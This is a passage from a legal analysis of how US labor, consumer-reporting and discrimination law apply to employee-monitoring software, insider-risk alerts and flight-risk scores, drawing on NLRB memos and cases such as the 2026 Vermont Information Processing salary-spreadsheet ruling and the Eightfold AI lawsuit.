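Employers had grounds to object to Abruzzo's monitoring proposal. Employment Law Worldview's *Turning the Page*, written by employer-side lawyers, criticized the "aggressive prosecution" of companies for merely having an overbroad rule they had not enforced. The criticism concerned her approach to workplace rules, but it also applies to the monitoring proposal, which she described as consistent with that approach. Under the proposal, a prosecutor could have established a presumed violation without showing that the monitoring deterred anyone or that a manager had ever acted on it.

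An employer could add that the phrase "viewed as a whole" gives little guidance to a company choosing software, since each tool might be lawful alone but unlawful in combination. Disclosing the monitoring might also help a thief avoid detection, and the exception for special circumstances only partly addressed that concern. The strongest reply to the first complaint is that employees cannot prove that secret monitoring deterred them, so requiring such proof would make most monitoring impossible to challenge.

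The proposal never became law. It was a prosecutor's position, and only the Board's members can adopt a new test. They never adopted this one. William Cowen, the acting General Counsel after President Trump dismissed Abruzzo, withdrew the memo and many others in GC 25-05. The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* page lists GC 23-02 as rescinded on February 14, 2025. The rescission ended the campaign for a new test and left the older precedents in force, including the decision on AdvancePierre's cameras. Frerick and colleagues want the Board to adopt a similar presumption.

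### Enforcement in 2026

Carey's February memo confirmed that Cowen's rescissions still stand. It also changed how the agency handles complaints about workplace rules, which matters because most monitoring relies on a written policy about confidential information or acceptable use. Under the memo, if a charge is based only on a rule's existence, with no sign that the employer enforced it or that it affected anyone, regional offices should seek a settlement and may dismiss the case. They should focus on rules that are unlawful on their face and not pursue a rule just because it is vague.

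A procedural change in the same memo may matter more to monitored employees. Someone who files a charge should be ready to present evidence within two weeks, and the agency will not send the employer a formal request for evidence until the employee's own evidence suggests a violation. In a surveillance case, the best evidence is usually the software's settings and search logs, which only the employer has. An employee who has seen a manager's careless email about the monitoring can meet this requirement, but one who only noticed that a supervisor knew more than they should may not.

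The current legal test for workplace rules, set by the 2023 decision *Stericycle*, may change. Under this test, a rule is presumptively unlawful if employees could reasonably read it as restricting their protected activity. The employer must then show that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not. A policy that makes all "compensation information" confidential could fail because employees might think it covers their own pay.

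In an August memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (GC 26-04), Carey (2026) disclosed that she was asking the Board to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, expects her to seek a standard that gives more weight to employers' business interests. Carey told regional offices to keep applying existing Board law in the meantime, so her request does not itself change what employers may do.

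She also plans to ask the Board to revisit *Miller Plastic Products*, a 2023 decision that broadly defined when an employee's complaint counts as concerted. If the Board narrows that definition, more messages like the Apple developer's will fall outside the Act, and employers will face less legal risk under it for reading them. The engineer's message should remain protected either way, because it asks a colleague to raise a shared pay problem with a manager.

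The Board now has the votes to make such changes. By long-standing custom, it overturns a precedent only if three members agree, according to Ogletree Deakins, another employer-side firm. For much of 2026 it had only three members, including Prouty. James Macy, a third Republican, took office on August 7. Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026) also reports that Prouty was confirmed for a second term, so Republicans hold a three-to-one majority, with one seat empty.

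The NLRB's new majority overturned its first precedent on September 23. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that it abandoned a set of tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. The decision concerns discipline, but it also affects which flagged messages put their writers at risk. For example, a harassment classifier can flag a furious message about unpaid overtime, and the employee who wrote it now has less room to argue that the anger was part of the protest.

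None of this makes it lawful to aim monitoring at organizers. The Amazon ruling against the two guards came from a Board with a Republican majority. In *Century Linen*, Prouty joined his colleagues in rejecting the surveillance claim but disagreed with them over the supervisor's remark the next day. The Board members differ most over how much a reasonable employee would infer from an ambiguous comment, and the Fifth Circuit overruled an earlier Board on the same point.

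### Whether monitored employees talk less

The law assumes that people who feel watched will stop talking about pay or unions, but it does not require proof that anyone did. In the Starbucks case, the company argued that no evidence showed the pregnant employee had felt threatened. The court found this irrelevant because the test is how a reasonable employee would see the situation. Lawyers therefore have little reason to measure how employees actually respond.

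Frerick and colleagues write that monitoring discourages workers from talking to one another and keeps them from building the trust that organizing requires. This is plausible, but their figures measure how common monitoring is, not how many conversations it prevents. They report that more than two-thirds of US workers are subject to at least one form of electronic monitoring. They also report employer surveillance in 36 percent of union elections in which the employer campaigned against the union, compared with 32 percent of all union elections.

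Bronfenbrenner comes closer to measuring an effect of surveillance, finding that unions won less often where organizers reported it. But this doesn't show that surveillance silenced workers, who may have talked as much as ever and then voted no.

A better test would compare the same workforce before and after the employer announced that software was reading its chat. A fall in messages about pay would not be enough, because employees might have moved the conversation to their own phones. Researchers would also need to ask them privately whether they still discussed pay with colleagues. The answer matters to the legal argument because the Act protects comparing salaries, which employees can still do in a personal group chat, even though they have lost a convenient channel.

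## When punishing an employee after an alert is unlawful

An employer that reads a message lawfully can still break the law by punishing its author. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to punish employees for protected activity, but it does not protect an employee who complains about pay from being punished for stealing files. Most cases therefore depend on the employer's real reason, which the NLRB and the courts determine with the Wright Line test, named after a 1980 Board decision.

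### How the Wright Line test works

The NLRB's General Counsel, who prosecutes the case, goes first. Gollin (2026), in *Custom Sign Consultants and Joseph J. Kierstyn*, lists three things that she must show to be more likely than not:

- The employee engaged in protected activity.
- The employer knew about it.
- The employer was hostile to the activity, and this hostility helped cause the punishment.

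Gollin is one of the agency's administrative law judges, who hold trials and whose decisions the Board can adopt or reverse.

Employers rarely admit hostility to protected activity, so judges usually infer it. They look at how soon the punishment followed the activity, and whether the employer gave false or changing explanations, skipped a real investigation, departed from its usual practice, or treated other employees more leniently for the same thing.

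If the General Counsel succeeds, the employer must prove that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity. Showing that it had a legitimate reason available is not enough. Suppose a company fires an engineer who talked about pay and also copied files to a USB stick. If it has only warned other employees for copying files, it will struggle to prove that it would have fired the engineer for copying files alone.

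The law also protects employees whom the employer wrongly believed to be engaged in protected activity. If a classifier mislabels an employee as an organizer and a manager fires that employee because of the label, the employer cannot use the mistake as a defense.

### The Vermont salary spreadsheet

In February 2022, Vermont Information Processing, which makes software for the beverage industry, fired four engineers after they shared their salaries with colleagues. *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Pan and Walker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Judge Pan wrote for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and Judge Walker dissented on part of the remedy.

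Christopher Bendel, one of the engineers, had told managers that he had offers from other companies. He then had an unhappy meeting with his supervisor about a restructuring plan. Later that day, his colleague Kaleb Noble asked him on the company's Google Workspace chat what he earned. Bendel earned $95,000 and Noble $87,000. They created a spreadsheet where people could list their pay, and Gordon Dragoon and Kestrel Swift joined them.

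About 25 coworkers added their details the next morning. One employee passed the spreadsheet to a supervisor, who sent it to the director of development, who forwarded it to the operations director. The file's ownership details listed Bendel as its creator. One entry stated that 100 percent of the developers were underpaid, and the executives assumed without checking that Bendel had written it. The two directors met at 11:26 a.m. Management disabled Bendel's accounts at about 11:32 and fired him at around noon.

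The other three engineers reacted in chat. They swore about management and discussed leaving and persuading a colleague to come with them. Dragoon said he had downloaded the spreadsheet and would send it to his personal email. The next day the company's IT director found the messages and forwarded them to management. Executives read them alongside the engineers' performance reviews, including one from two years earlier in which Swift had called the job "a loveless exchange of labor for currency". The company fired all three that day.

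The opinion mentions no monitoring software. Management received the spreadsheet through a chain of employees, and the court does not explain how the IT director found the chats. But an insider-risk product could have scored much of what happened, such as the download, the plan to use a private email account and the hostile messages. The executives also combined messages with personnel records by hand, as such a product can do automatically.

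An administrative law judge ruled for all four engineers in 2023. The company had cited a message in which Noble wrote "Purge your computers, boys". According to the news site VTDigger, the judge found that nobody had deleted anything and that the company never asked Noble what he meant. The judge thought Noble was most likely afraid that managers would see the engineers' insults. The Board upheld the ruling in November 2024, and the company appealed.

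### What the court enforced and what it sent back

On May 26, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that the company had fired Bendel illegally. The company conceded that the spreadsheet was part of its reason, so the only question was whether it would have fired him anyway. It offered several explanations:

- It objected to the disruptive way Bendel had shared salaries and not to the sharing itself. The court replied that employers could evade the law by relabeling protected activity as disruption.
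- Bendel had used company systems for non-business purposes. The court accepted that employers may restrict such use, but the executives had not mentioned it when they decided to fire him, and the company offered no evidence that it had ever disciplined anyone else for it.
- The spreadsheet was misleading. The Board had found that "100% underpaid" was an opinion, and the court saw no reason to overturn that finding.
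- Bendel was hostile to the company. His managers had still planned a role for him after the unhappy meeting, and they found his chat messages only after firing him, so the messages could not have been a reason.

If an employer searches an employee's messages after dismissing the employee, whatever it finds cannot have been a reason for the dismissal.

In *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ordered the company to offer Bendel his job back, pay his lost earnings and remove the firing from its files. The judgment came more than four years after he was fired. Bendel had long since found other work, but the court held that he was entitled to the offer even if he might decline it.

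The court did not decide whether the company broke the law by firing Dragoon, Noble and Swift. The General Counsel's complaint accused the company of firing them for creating and sharing the spreadsheet. The administrative law judge found that it had fired them for their chats about the spreadsheet and about Bendel's dismissal, which the court considered close enough to the complaint. The Board then added their chats about "workplace conditions" as a reason for the firings. The court held that this phrase could cover anything from salaries to cafeteria food, and that the company had no fair warning that it would need to answer such a broad claim.

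The court thought the error had harmed the company's defense. The company had used the chats as evidence of a bad attitude, and it might have argued differently if it had known the Board could treat them as protected. The Board had also dismissed the company's worry about purged computers as a pretext, but it had made no such finding about the engineers' talk of quitting or contacting a former colleague. The court sent the three cases back to the Board.

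In a case based on months of exported chat, this ruling puts pressure on the General Counsel to identify the protected messages early, which is hard if only the employer has the full export.

The court also left open how much an employee may abuse management while engaging in protected talk. In a commentary published before the ruling, Oliai, a Harvard law student, reported that one judge had asked at oral argument why talk of unionizing should excuse "extremely disloyal and vile things" said a minute later. Oliai argued that organizing often depends on the freedom to complain, and that without it employers could fire organizers just for giving offense. The Board has since dropped the tests that gave outbursts some leeway, so these cases will probably depend more on whether the employer punishes similar language when it has nothing to do with pay or unions.

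### A search for disloyalty that found a union

The closest precedent for an insider-risk alert is a Board decision about a nonprofit that provides television captions. *National Captioning Institute, Inc* (Ring, McFerran and Kaplan, 2019) describes how the nonprofit's president, Jill Toschi, searched the in-house chat system for the messages of one employee, Janice Marie Hall. Toschi testified that she was checking a rumor that Hall and a coworker planned to quit and set up a competing business with a client. She found no such plan, but found Hall telling a colleague, "we are starting a union".

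Toschi sent the chat logs to the head of human resources, who wrote "violation of policy" in the margin next to Hall's question about how to connect a personal laptop to the company network. Toschi then had the IT manager search all employees' chats and prepare weekly summaries. The chief executive suggested search terms, including "union" and "organize".

The company soon announced that it was closing the Dallas office and invited staff there to apply to work remotely. It approved 27 applicants and rejected Hall and Mike Lukas, another union supporter. It said it had considered productivity, quality, reliability, disciplinary record and seniority. Hall was one of the most senior people in the office. Lukas was in the lowest of four performance bands, but the company kept a colleague in the same band who was hired at the same time and had taken longer to pass the same exams. Only a month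 earlier, a manager had expected to let that colleague go.

The Board found that the company had unlawfully discharged Hall and Lukas because they supported the union. The company had not treated people in the same performance band alike, although the bands looked neutral. The case shows how an employer that begins a search over a plausible security concern can both learn of protected activity and find unrelated violations to punish.

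### Security and confidentiality as the stated reason

Google's 2019 firings raised the same problem in a company where employees can look up a great deal about one another. Laurence Berland had been organizing against Google's hiring of IRI Consultants, the firm that had scored hospital workers on how likely they were to support a union. Berland said Google fired him for looking at other employees' calendars, which broke a company policy. Kathryn Spiers had created a pop-up message for colleagues who visited IRI's website. Google fired her too, saying she had violated security policies.

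In December 2020 the NLRB's prosecutors issued a complaint alleging that both firings were unlawful. A complaint is an accusation that a judge must then hear, though The Verge later wrote that the NLRB had "found" the firings unlawful. In January 2022 the judge criticized Google's broad attempt to withhold documents about IRI by claiming legal privilege. The case appears to have ended in a private settlement, so it did not resolve whether the security rules were the real reason for the firings.

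Logged calendar lookups, like the searches in the OpenAI recorder case, cannot show why someone made them. An employee trying to learn whether managers are meeting an anti-union consultant could leave the same log entries as a spy.

In Custom Sign Consultants (2026), the employer cited confidentiality after firing a worker who had talked about wages. Joseph Kierstyn operated a cutting machine at the Chicago sign maker, which had about ten staff. In May 2024 he compared pay with his coworkers and urged a lower-paid one to ask for a raise. A manager told him he was "no longer allowed to discuss wages", and the owner fired him six days later. Gollin believed Kierstyn's account that the owner was tired of him "acting like a union rep".

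In its dismissal letter, the company gave "constant unsatisfactory workmanship" as the reason. After Kierstyn filed charges, it also accused him of breaching its safety, attendance and confidentiality policies. Kierstyn's timecards did show that he often arrived late or left early, which could have been a legitimate reason to fire him. But the company had never disciplined him for it, although it had given another worker written warnings for lateness. Gollin ruled that the company had not proved it would have fired Kierstyn anyway.

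Some managers don't know that employees may legally discuss pay. Ramirez (2026), in *Go–Mart, Inc*, ruled against a West Virginia convenience store that had warned a deli clerk for telling colleagues about a pay offer, then dropped her promotion and changed her shifts until she quit. Managers at three levels testified that they learned of the right to discuss wages only after she filed a charge. An investigator unaware of that right would treat an alert about a pay conversation as a confirmed policy breach. The case also shows that the law covers punishments short of firing, such as a worse schedule.

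### Complaints and data that the Act does not protect

The General Counsel loses if the employee's activity was not protected, however hostile the employer was. Sending a complaint to many colleagues does not by itself make it a shared complaint. Ellen Shen, the Apple developer who sent mass messages about her own grievances, lost in May 2026 because her activity was not protected. Apple had fired her for disruptive behavior that broke its conduct policy, according to Bloomberg Government.

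Board members can disagree about whether an employee's activity is protected. NLRB (2024) summarizes a case against Davis Defense Group, which fired an employee who had emailed coworkers and a government client about scheduling concerns. The majority found no protected activity and ruled for the company on the firing, while one member would have found the activity protected. A different majority held that the company had still broken the law when it earlier told the employee to get a supervisor's approval before sending such emails.

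Employees can also lose protection because of how they obtain information. The Board has long distinguished between employees who share pay figures they learned in the ordinary course of their work and those who take them from files they had no permission to open. The Vermont spreadsheet avoided this problem because people typed in their own salaries. If Bendel had exported the payroll database, the company could have argued much more convincingly that it would have fired anyone for doing so.

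An employee's theft can also limit the remedy. Pan and Walker discuss a 1996 case in which another appeals court held that a security company should not have to reinstate guards if they had stolen at work, even if hostility to their union also played a part in the firing. The Vermont company argued that the same should apply to Bendel, as a "disloyal and untrustworthy" engineer. The court refused because the Board had already rejected the company's claims of disloyalty.

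### Whether a flag counts as knowledge

None of these employers learned about protected activity from a classifier, and no published ruling appears to address whether a flag alone shows that an employer knew of it. Existing rules are fairly clear if a person has read the message. Gollin explains that when a supervisor or agent knows of protected activity, the Board attributes that knowledge to whoever made the decision, unless the employer produces credible evidence to the contrary. An analyst whose job is to read flagged messages would probably count as an agent.

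An employer's denial that it knew of protected activity is not conclusive either. Rogers (2024), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Board's finding that a property company knew of an engineer's union activity, based on the timing of the dismissal and the company's false explanations.

The case is harder when nobody read the message. Suppose the software flags an employee's chat about pay, their risk score rises, and a manager who sees only the score fires them. The employer would argue that having a label in a database doesn't count as knowing about the chat, any more than having an unopened email counts as knowing what it says. The General Counsel could reply that the employer wrote the rule that flagged the chat, received the result and acted on it.

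The wording of an alert's label may determine whether the employer knew about protected activity. A manager who sees "salary discussion" next to an employee's name has learned something about that activity without opening the chat, but would learn much less from "policy match." A triage agent's summary that mentions a pay complaint would probably be enough to establish knowledge once someone had read it. Pseudonymization helps the employer only if the names stayed hidden from everyone involved until after the decision.

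Judges sometimes infer an employer's knowledge from the size of the workplace. Gollin did so partly because about ten people worked in one small, open shop and didn't try to hide their conversations. Monitoring software can give a large employer a similar view of its staff, but a judge would have to extend the rule to infer knowledge from that.

An employer that knows an employee is engaged in protected activity may not punish the employee for misconduct in the course of that activity that never happened, even if the employer honestly believes it did. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), where a company had fired two men after hearing a false report that they had threatened to use dynamite to bring in a union. The rule could cover an organizer whom a company fires because a classifier mistook an angry message about pay for a threat.

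Law firms have advised employers to limit what investigators read. Rosen and Kosakoff, in *Forensic Review During Investigations*, recommended tailoring searches of employees' email to the matter under investigation. They were responding to Abruzzo's 2022 memo, which the agency has since withdrawn, but the advice still makes sense. An investigator who never reads an employee's pay complaints cannot tell the person who decides on punishment about them.

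### Whether a neutral score can hide the motive

A manager who wants to remove an organizer can make the decision look routine by waiting for a high risk score and citing it, as National Captioning cited its performance criteria. The best evidence of whether the score is a pretext is how the employer treated other people with similar scores. If it fired the organizer but only spoke to four colleagues who scored higher, the score probably wasn't the real reason.

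The hostility could also come earlier, from whoever chose what the software counts. If an administrator adds a risk indicator based on a keyword policy for discussions of pay, the manager who later acts on the score may have no hostile motive. The General Counsel would then have to connect the administrator's choice to the manager's decision.

In a hypothetical monitoring system, an alert appears at 70 points. An engineer's file downloads score 55 points, and a flagged chat about pay adds 20, for a total of 75. An investigator opens the case and discovers that the engineer copied source code to a private account. Without the pay chat, the score would have been 55, and no one would have investigated.

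The employer would say that it fires anyone who copies source code, which is a strong defense if its records show this. The engineer would reply that the employer would never have known about the copying without the protected message. This reply has some force because, under Wright Line, the question is what the employer would have done without the protected activity.

But the Act also bars the Board from ordering reinstatement or back pay for someone fired "for cause". The Board relied on that limit in the Anheuser-Busch case when it refused to reinstate employees whose misconduct had been recorded by cameras that the company had unlawfully installed without bargaining. The engineer's chances would be better if the employer had added the pay rule to find people discussing pay, because the investigation itself would then be a response to protected activity.

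Both sides would need to recalculate the score without the message. Vendors such as Microsoft do not publish the weights, so even the employer might need the vendor's help to do this.

### How an employee would find out

Employees in these cases often learned why they were dismissed because a manager said too much. Swift told VTDigger that the chief financial officer called and said Swift was unhappy at the company. When Swift disagreed, the officer said that Swift's "written word contradicted that", which revealed that the company had been reading the chats. Kierstyn followed the owner into his office and asked for the reason. An employee who is told only that "an internal review found policy violations" learns far less about the reason.

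Documents provided much of the remaining evidence. Gollin relied on text messages between the sign company's owner and office manager, and the captioning case included annotated chat logs and emails about search terms. But the General Counsel usually gets such records after she has decided that a charge deserves a full investigation or a trial. Before that, the employee must submit initial evidence by the agency's two-week deadline. Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026) says the charge then waits until a staff member has time to investigate it.

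Employees generally have six months to file a charge, and the evidence may disappear sooner. An employer that uses Purview's shortest retention setting loses its copy of a flagged message after a month. A subpoena for "communications about the dismissal" might also miss the most useful records, which are the policy's settings on the relevant date, the indicators that raised the score, and the history of who opened the alert.

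The analyst who handled the alert may be the most important witness. Gollin explains that if a party fails to call a witness who is under its control and likely to favor it, the judge may assume that the testimony would have hurt that party. The rule would generally apply to an analyst who still works for the employer, but not to one who has left. It cannot apply if the software ranked the employee and nobody reviewed the alert, because there is no analyst to call.

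## Job searching and scores that predict who will leave

Looking for another job is usually not protected activity, so the Wright Line test does little to help most job seekers. An employer that reads an analyst's email to a recruiter can generally fire the analyst for sending it and openly give that as the reason. The limits on employers come mostly from consumer-reporting and discrimination law, and from labor law when colleagues act together.

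Some employers check what employees do with files after they resign. Others try to predict who will resign, using browsing, messages, CV files or signs of unhappiness. Security vendors can justify both by pointing to employees who take data when they leave, but that risk is a much better reason for the checks than for the predictions.

### Checks on people who have resigned

An employee who has given notice can still open the company's files, will soon lose that access, and may be about to join a competitor. These are sensible reasons to look more closely at the employee's downloads for a few weeks. Purview's departing-user template starts from a resignation date.

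A widely quoted figure in support of such checks comes from a 2009 survey paid for by Symantec, which sold DLP software. The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, questioned 945 people who had lost or left a job in the previous year, and 59 percent admitted taking confidential company information. Email lists were the most common item, so the 59 percent includes people who kept their contacts and is not a rate of serious theft.

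Even a low rate of theft among leavers would make these checks far more accurate than scanning everyone. Suppose 5 percent of leavers take something serious. The detector from the earlier example flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else, so about 83 percent of its alerts about leavers would be right, compared with 4 percent when it scanned the whole company. If only 1 percent of leavers were thieves, nearly half of the alerts would still be right.

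The 1 percent false-positive rate may be an underestimate, though, because people who are leaving have innocent reasons to copy files, such as saving payslips, performance reviews and portfolio samples. The analyst's list of projects could be an ordinary addition to a CV or a list of confidential clients, and an investigator would have to open it to find out.

### How a flight-risk score is built

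A flight-risk score estimates how likely an employee is to quit within a set period, such as a year. The usual method starts with records of past and present employees, each labeled as having stayed or left. A statistical model learns how strongly each recorded fact went with leaving, and the employer applies the model to its current staff. Logistic regression, a simple version, adds up the facts (x) multiplied by their learned weights (b) and converts the total into a probability:

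z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of leaving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The weights in this example are invented. The starting value is −2.5, which gives an employee with nothing notable on file an 8 percent chance of leaving. Three years without a promotion adds 0.9, pay below the market rate adds 0.7, and a new manager adds 0.4. An employee with all three has a total of −0.5 and a 38 percent chance of leaving. If the employer also monitors browsing and sees that the employee has visited job sites, that adds 1.2 and raises the chance to 67 percent.

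The employer already has promotion, pay and manager data in its HR system, but to use browsing data it has to monitor everyone's web use, including that of employees who don't plan to leave.

Security and HR vendors have both sold predictions of which employees will leave. Christl found that Forcepoint's behavior analytics counted signs that someone planned to leave as "negative workplace behavior". Visier, which sells workforce analytics to HR departments, offers a "risk of exit" prediction to help managers keep people. HR could therefore offer an employee a pay rise while the security team investigates the same person.

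Vendors' accuracy figures can mislead here, as they can in threat detection. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, said in 2019 that the company's software could predict with 95 percent accuracy which employees were about to quit. If 10 percent of staff quit in a year, a program that predicted no departures would be 90 percent accurate, and one that missed half of the leavers but made no other mistakes would be 95 percent accurate.

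### Why prediction adds little to security

Most people who quit steal nothing, so a prediction that someone will quit is only weak evidence of theft. Of 100 employees who each have a 38 percent chance of leaving, about 38 will leave. If 5 percent of leavers take something serious, about two of the 100 will do so. At the same rate, about five of 100 people who have already resigned will do so, and the employer needs only resignation dates from HR to identify that group. This comparison assumes that a high score is not itself associated with a greater tendency to steal, which a vendor could try to disprove.

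The better argument for prediction is that some people copy files before they give notice, so a check that begins on the resignation date may come too late. But employers that already keep file logs can look back over the preceding weeks once someone resigns. This will not stop the copying, but it may identify the files in time for a lawyer to demand their return. Rules that block large transfers of sensitive files apply to everyone and do not require guessing who plans to leave.

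Acting on the score can also make it come true. A manager who learns that the analyst is a "high flight risk" may give the next big project to someone else, and the analyst, who was only curious about the recruiter's call, may then decide to leave. The departure is recorded as a correct prediction. If the employer instead offers a raise and the analyst stays, the prediction looks wrong even if it was right.

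### Quitting alone and quitting together

Section 7 does not protect an analyst who privately applies for a better job, because the analyst is not acting with or for colleagues. But having a job offer does not remove an employee's protection for other activity. Christopher Bendel, the Vermont engineer, had told his managers about offers from other companies, and his employer still broke the law by firing him over the salary spreadsheet.

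If several engineers write to their manager, "Fix the pay gap by Friday or we will all resign," the Act probably protects them because they are using the threat to press a shared demand. Their position is weaker if they simply agree to join a competitor, or if one of them recruits the others to join it while still on the payroll, because the employer can call that disloyalty. The Board may have to consider this for the other three Vermont engineers, whose cases the D.C. Circuit sent back.

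In a May 2023 memo, GC 23-08, Jennifer Abruzzo tried to bring more of this activity under the Act. She argued that most noncompete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor after they leave, violate the Act because employees who cannot work elsewhere in their field cannot credibly threaten to resign together. She also thought the agreements deterred employees from seeking work at a competitor together, or from urging colleagues to join them there as part of a wider protest. She conceded that Board law did not clearly recognize a right to resign as a group, but argued that the right followed from existing principles.

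A second memo, GC 25-01 of October 2024, covered "stay-or-pay" terms, under which employees who leave early must repay a bonus or the cost of their training. Abruzzo wanted the Board to presume these terms unlawful. Under her proposal, an employer could justify one by showing that the employee had freely accepted it in return for a benefit, that the repayment amount and the required length of stay were reasonable, and that employees dismissed without cause would not have to repay.

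William Cowen rescinded both memos in February 2025, along with the one on electronic monitoring. The Board had not adopted either position as a general rule, so the rescissions mainly changed what the agency's lawyers would prosecute. They did not affect state noncompete laws, such as California's, which makes most noncompetes void.

Noncompetes affect monitoring because they give an employer a reason to care where an employee goes next. An analyst's email to a recruiter shows by itself only that the analyst may leave, but if the analyst has signed a noncompete, an investigator can treat the email as evidence of a coming breach of contract.

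Flight-risk scores for whole teams raise labor law issues again. If the score jumps in one warehouse, the most likely cause may be a shared grievance, and the workers may be about to organize over it. Whole Foods used turnover as one metric in its map of stores likely to unionize. An employer that raises pay in the warehouse in response to the score, before any campaign has begun, has an ordinary business reason, but if it uses the score to look for organizers, the Board's rules on surveillance apply.

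### When a score is a consumer report

An employee with a flight-risk score may have more rights under a 1970 law about credit bureaus than under labor law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates "consumer reports" and defines a consumer simply as an individual. A score is a consumer report if it meets these conditions:

- It comes from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply reports to others.
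- It bears on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living.
- Someone uses it, or expects to use it, for a purpose the Act covers. One such purpose is evaluating a person for hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a prediction that someone will quit plausibly describes a personal characteristic, and a manager who consults it before deciding on a promotion is using it to evaluate an employee. The argument over whether the Act applies is mostly about who produced the prediction. An employer that builds its own model from its own records is not supplying a report to anyone else, so the Act does not apply. A vendor that combines data from several employers, or adds people's social media profiles, looks much more like a consumer reporting agency.

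The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took this view in *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), a circular to other enforcement agencies. The circular listed "likelihood that a worker will leave their job" and union organizing among the things employers use scores to predict. In one example, the developer of an app that scores drivers could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the scores, such as the developer's other customers or public data.

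Insider-risk products usually run as licensed software on the employer's own data, which makes it harder to establish that their vendors are consumer reporting agencies. In 1997, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff concluded that a company selling software for compiling credit reports was not an agency because it did not assemble anything itself. The CFPB answered that vendors now provide continuing services and that the software itself may evaluate workers. It also distinguished a 2019 appeals court ruling that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, did not become an agency by licensing software to lenders. *CFPB Issues Guidance With Aggressive Interpretation of FCRA Applicability to Employee Monitoring*, from Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, accepted the circular's treatment of background dossiers as nothing new but warned that other parts created new compliance problems.

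If the analyst's score counts as a consumer report, the employer needs the analyst's permission before obtaining it. Before demoting or firing the analyst because of the score, the employer must generally give the analyst a copy of the report and notice, and it must give notice again when it acts. The analyst can ask the vendor for the file and for the names of everyone who obtained a report on the analyst for employment purposes in the past two years. If the analyst disputes something in the file, the vendor must investigate, then correct or delete whatever is wrong or can't be verified.

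These rights have weak points. Frerick and colleagues note that employers can easily get permission, because few workers are in a position to refuse. Predictions are also hard to dispute. The analyst can show that the model used the wrong promotion date, but can hardly prove that a 38 percent chance of leaving should have been 20 percent.

The Act also excludes certain reports made to an employer that is investigating suspected misconduct or checking compliance with its own written policies. An outside firm's report that an employee may have copied source code could fit this exclusion. The employer would then only have to give the employee a summary of the report after acting on it. A flight-risk score fits less well, because planning to leave is not misconduct. Employees may therefore have more rights when a firm predicts they will quit than when it accuses them of theft, even though a mistaken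 accusation would hurt them more.

### What remains after the circular's withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought wrote that the bureau was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. He said that many of the bureau's guidance documents had misread the law, but did not say whether the circular was one of them. He also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

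The statute did not change. The circular never bound anyone outside the bureau, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The FTC and state attorneys general can still enforce the Act, and employees can sue. Employees can recover $100 to $1,000 each for willful violations without proving a financial loss, which makes class actions worthwhile.

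The main test of the theory is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), in which Kistler and Bhaumik sued a California company whose software scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and device activity, combines them with material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and gives applicants no chance to see or correct the result. They must prove that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the Act, but not that the score is biased.

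Eightfold replied that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also disputes the facts, saying its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on August 4 and had not ruled by the start of September.

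If the court accepts the "internal use" argument, most insider-risk vendors would have the same defense. A ruling for the applicants might cover fewer products than it first appears to, because it could rest on the outside data that Eightfold allegedly collects. A tool that scores employees using only their employer's logs could still fall outside the Act. *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), a TechTarget opinion piece, argues that legislators should settle the matter, not judges applying decades-old law. The applicants reply that Congress already settled it in 1970, when supporters of the bill worried that computerized files would make people unemployable.

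### Pregnancy, illness and age

A model trained on past departures can pick up facts that an employer may not lawfully act on. For example, the model may link quitting to parental leave, a run of medical appointments, or visits to the maternity page on the HR site. Any of these could raise a pregnant employee's score before she has told anyone about the pregnancy, and her manager would see only the label "high flight risk".

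A manager who denies a pregnant employee a promotion because a score predicts she will leave may not know she is pregnant, so she would struggle to prove intentional discrimination. She could instead argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which treats pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination, the employer would then have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary to the business. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, but she could still bring the claim herself.

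Leave records are an even riskier input. Employers may not hold leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act against an employee in decisions such as promotion or discipline. If a model counts those absences as a sign that an employee will quit, and the employer relies on its score in such a decision, the absences have counted against the employee, even if the manager did not intend it.

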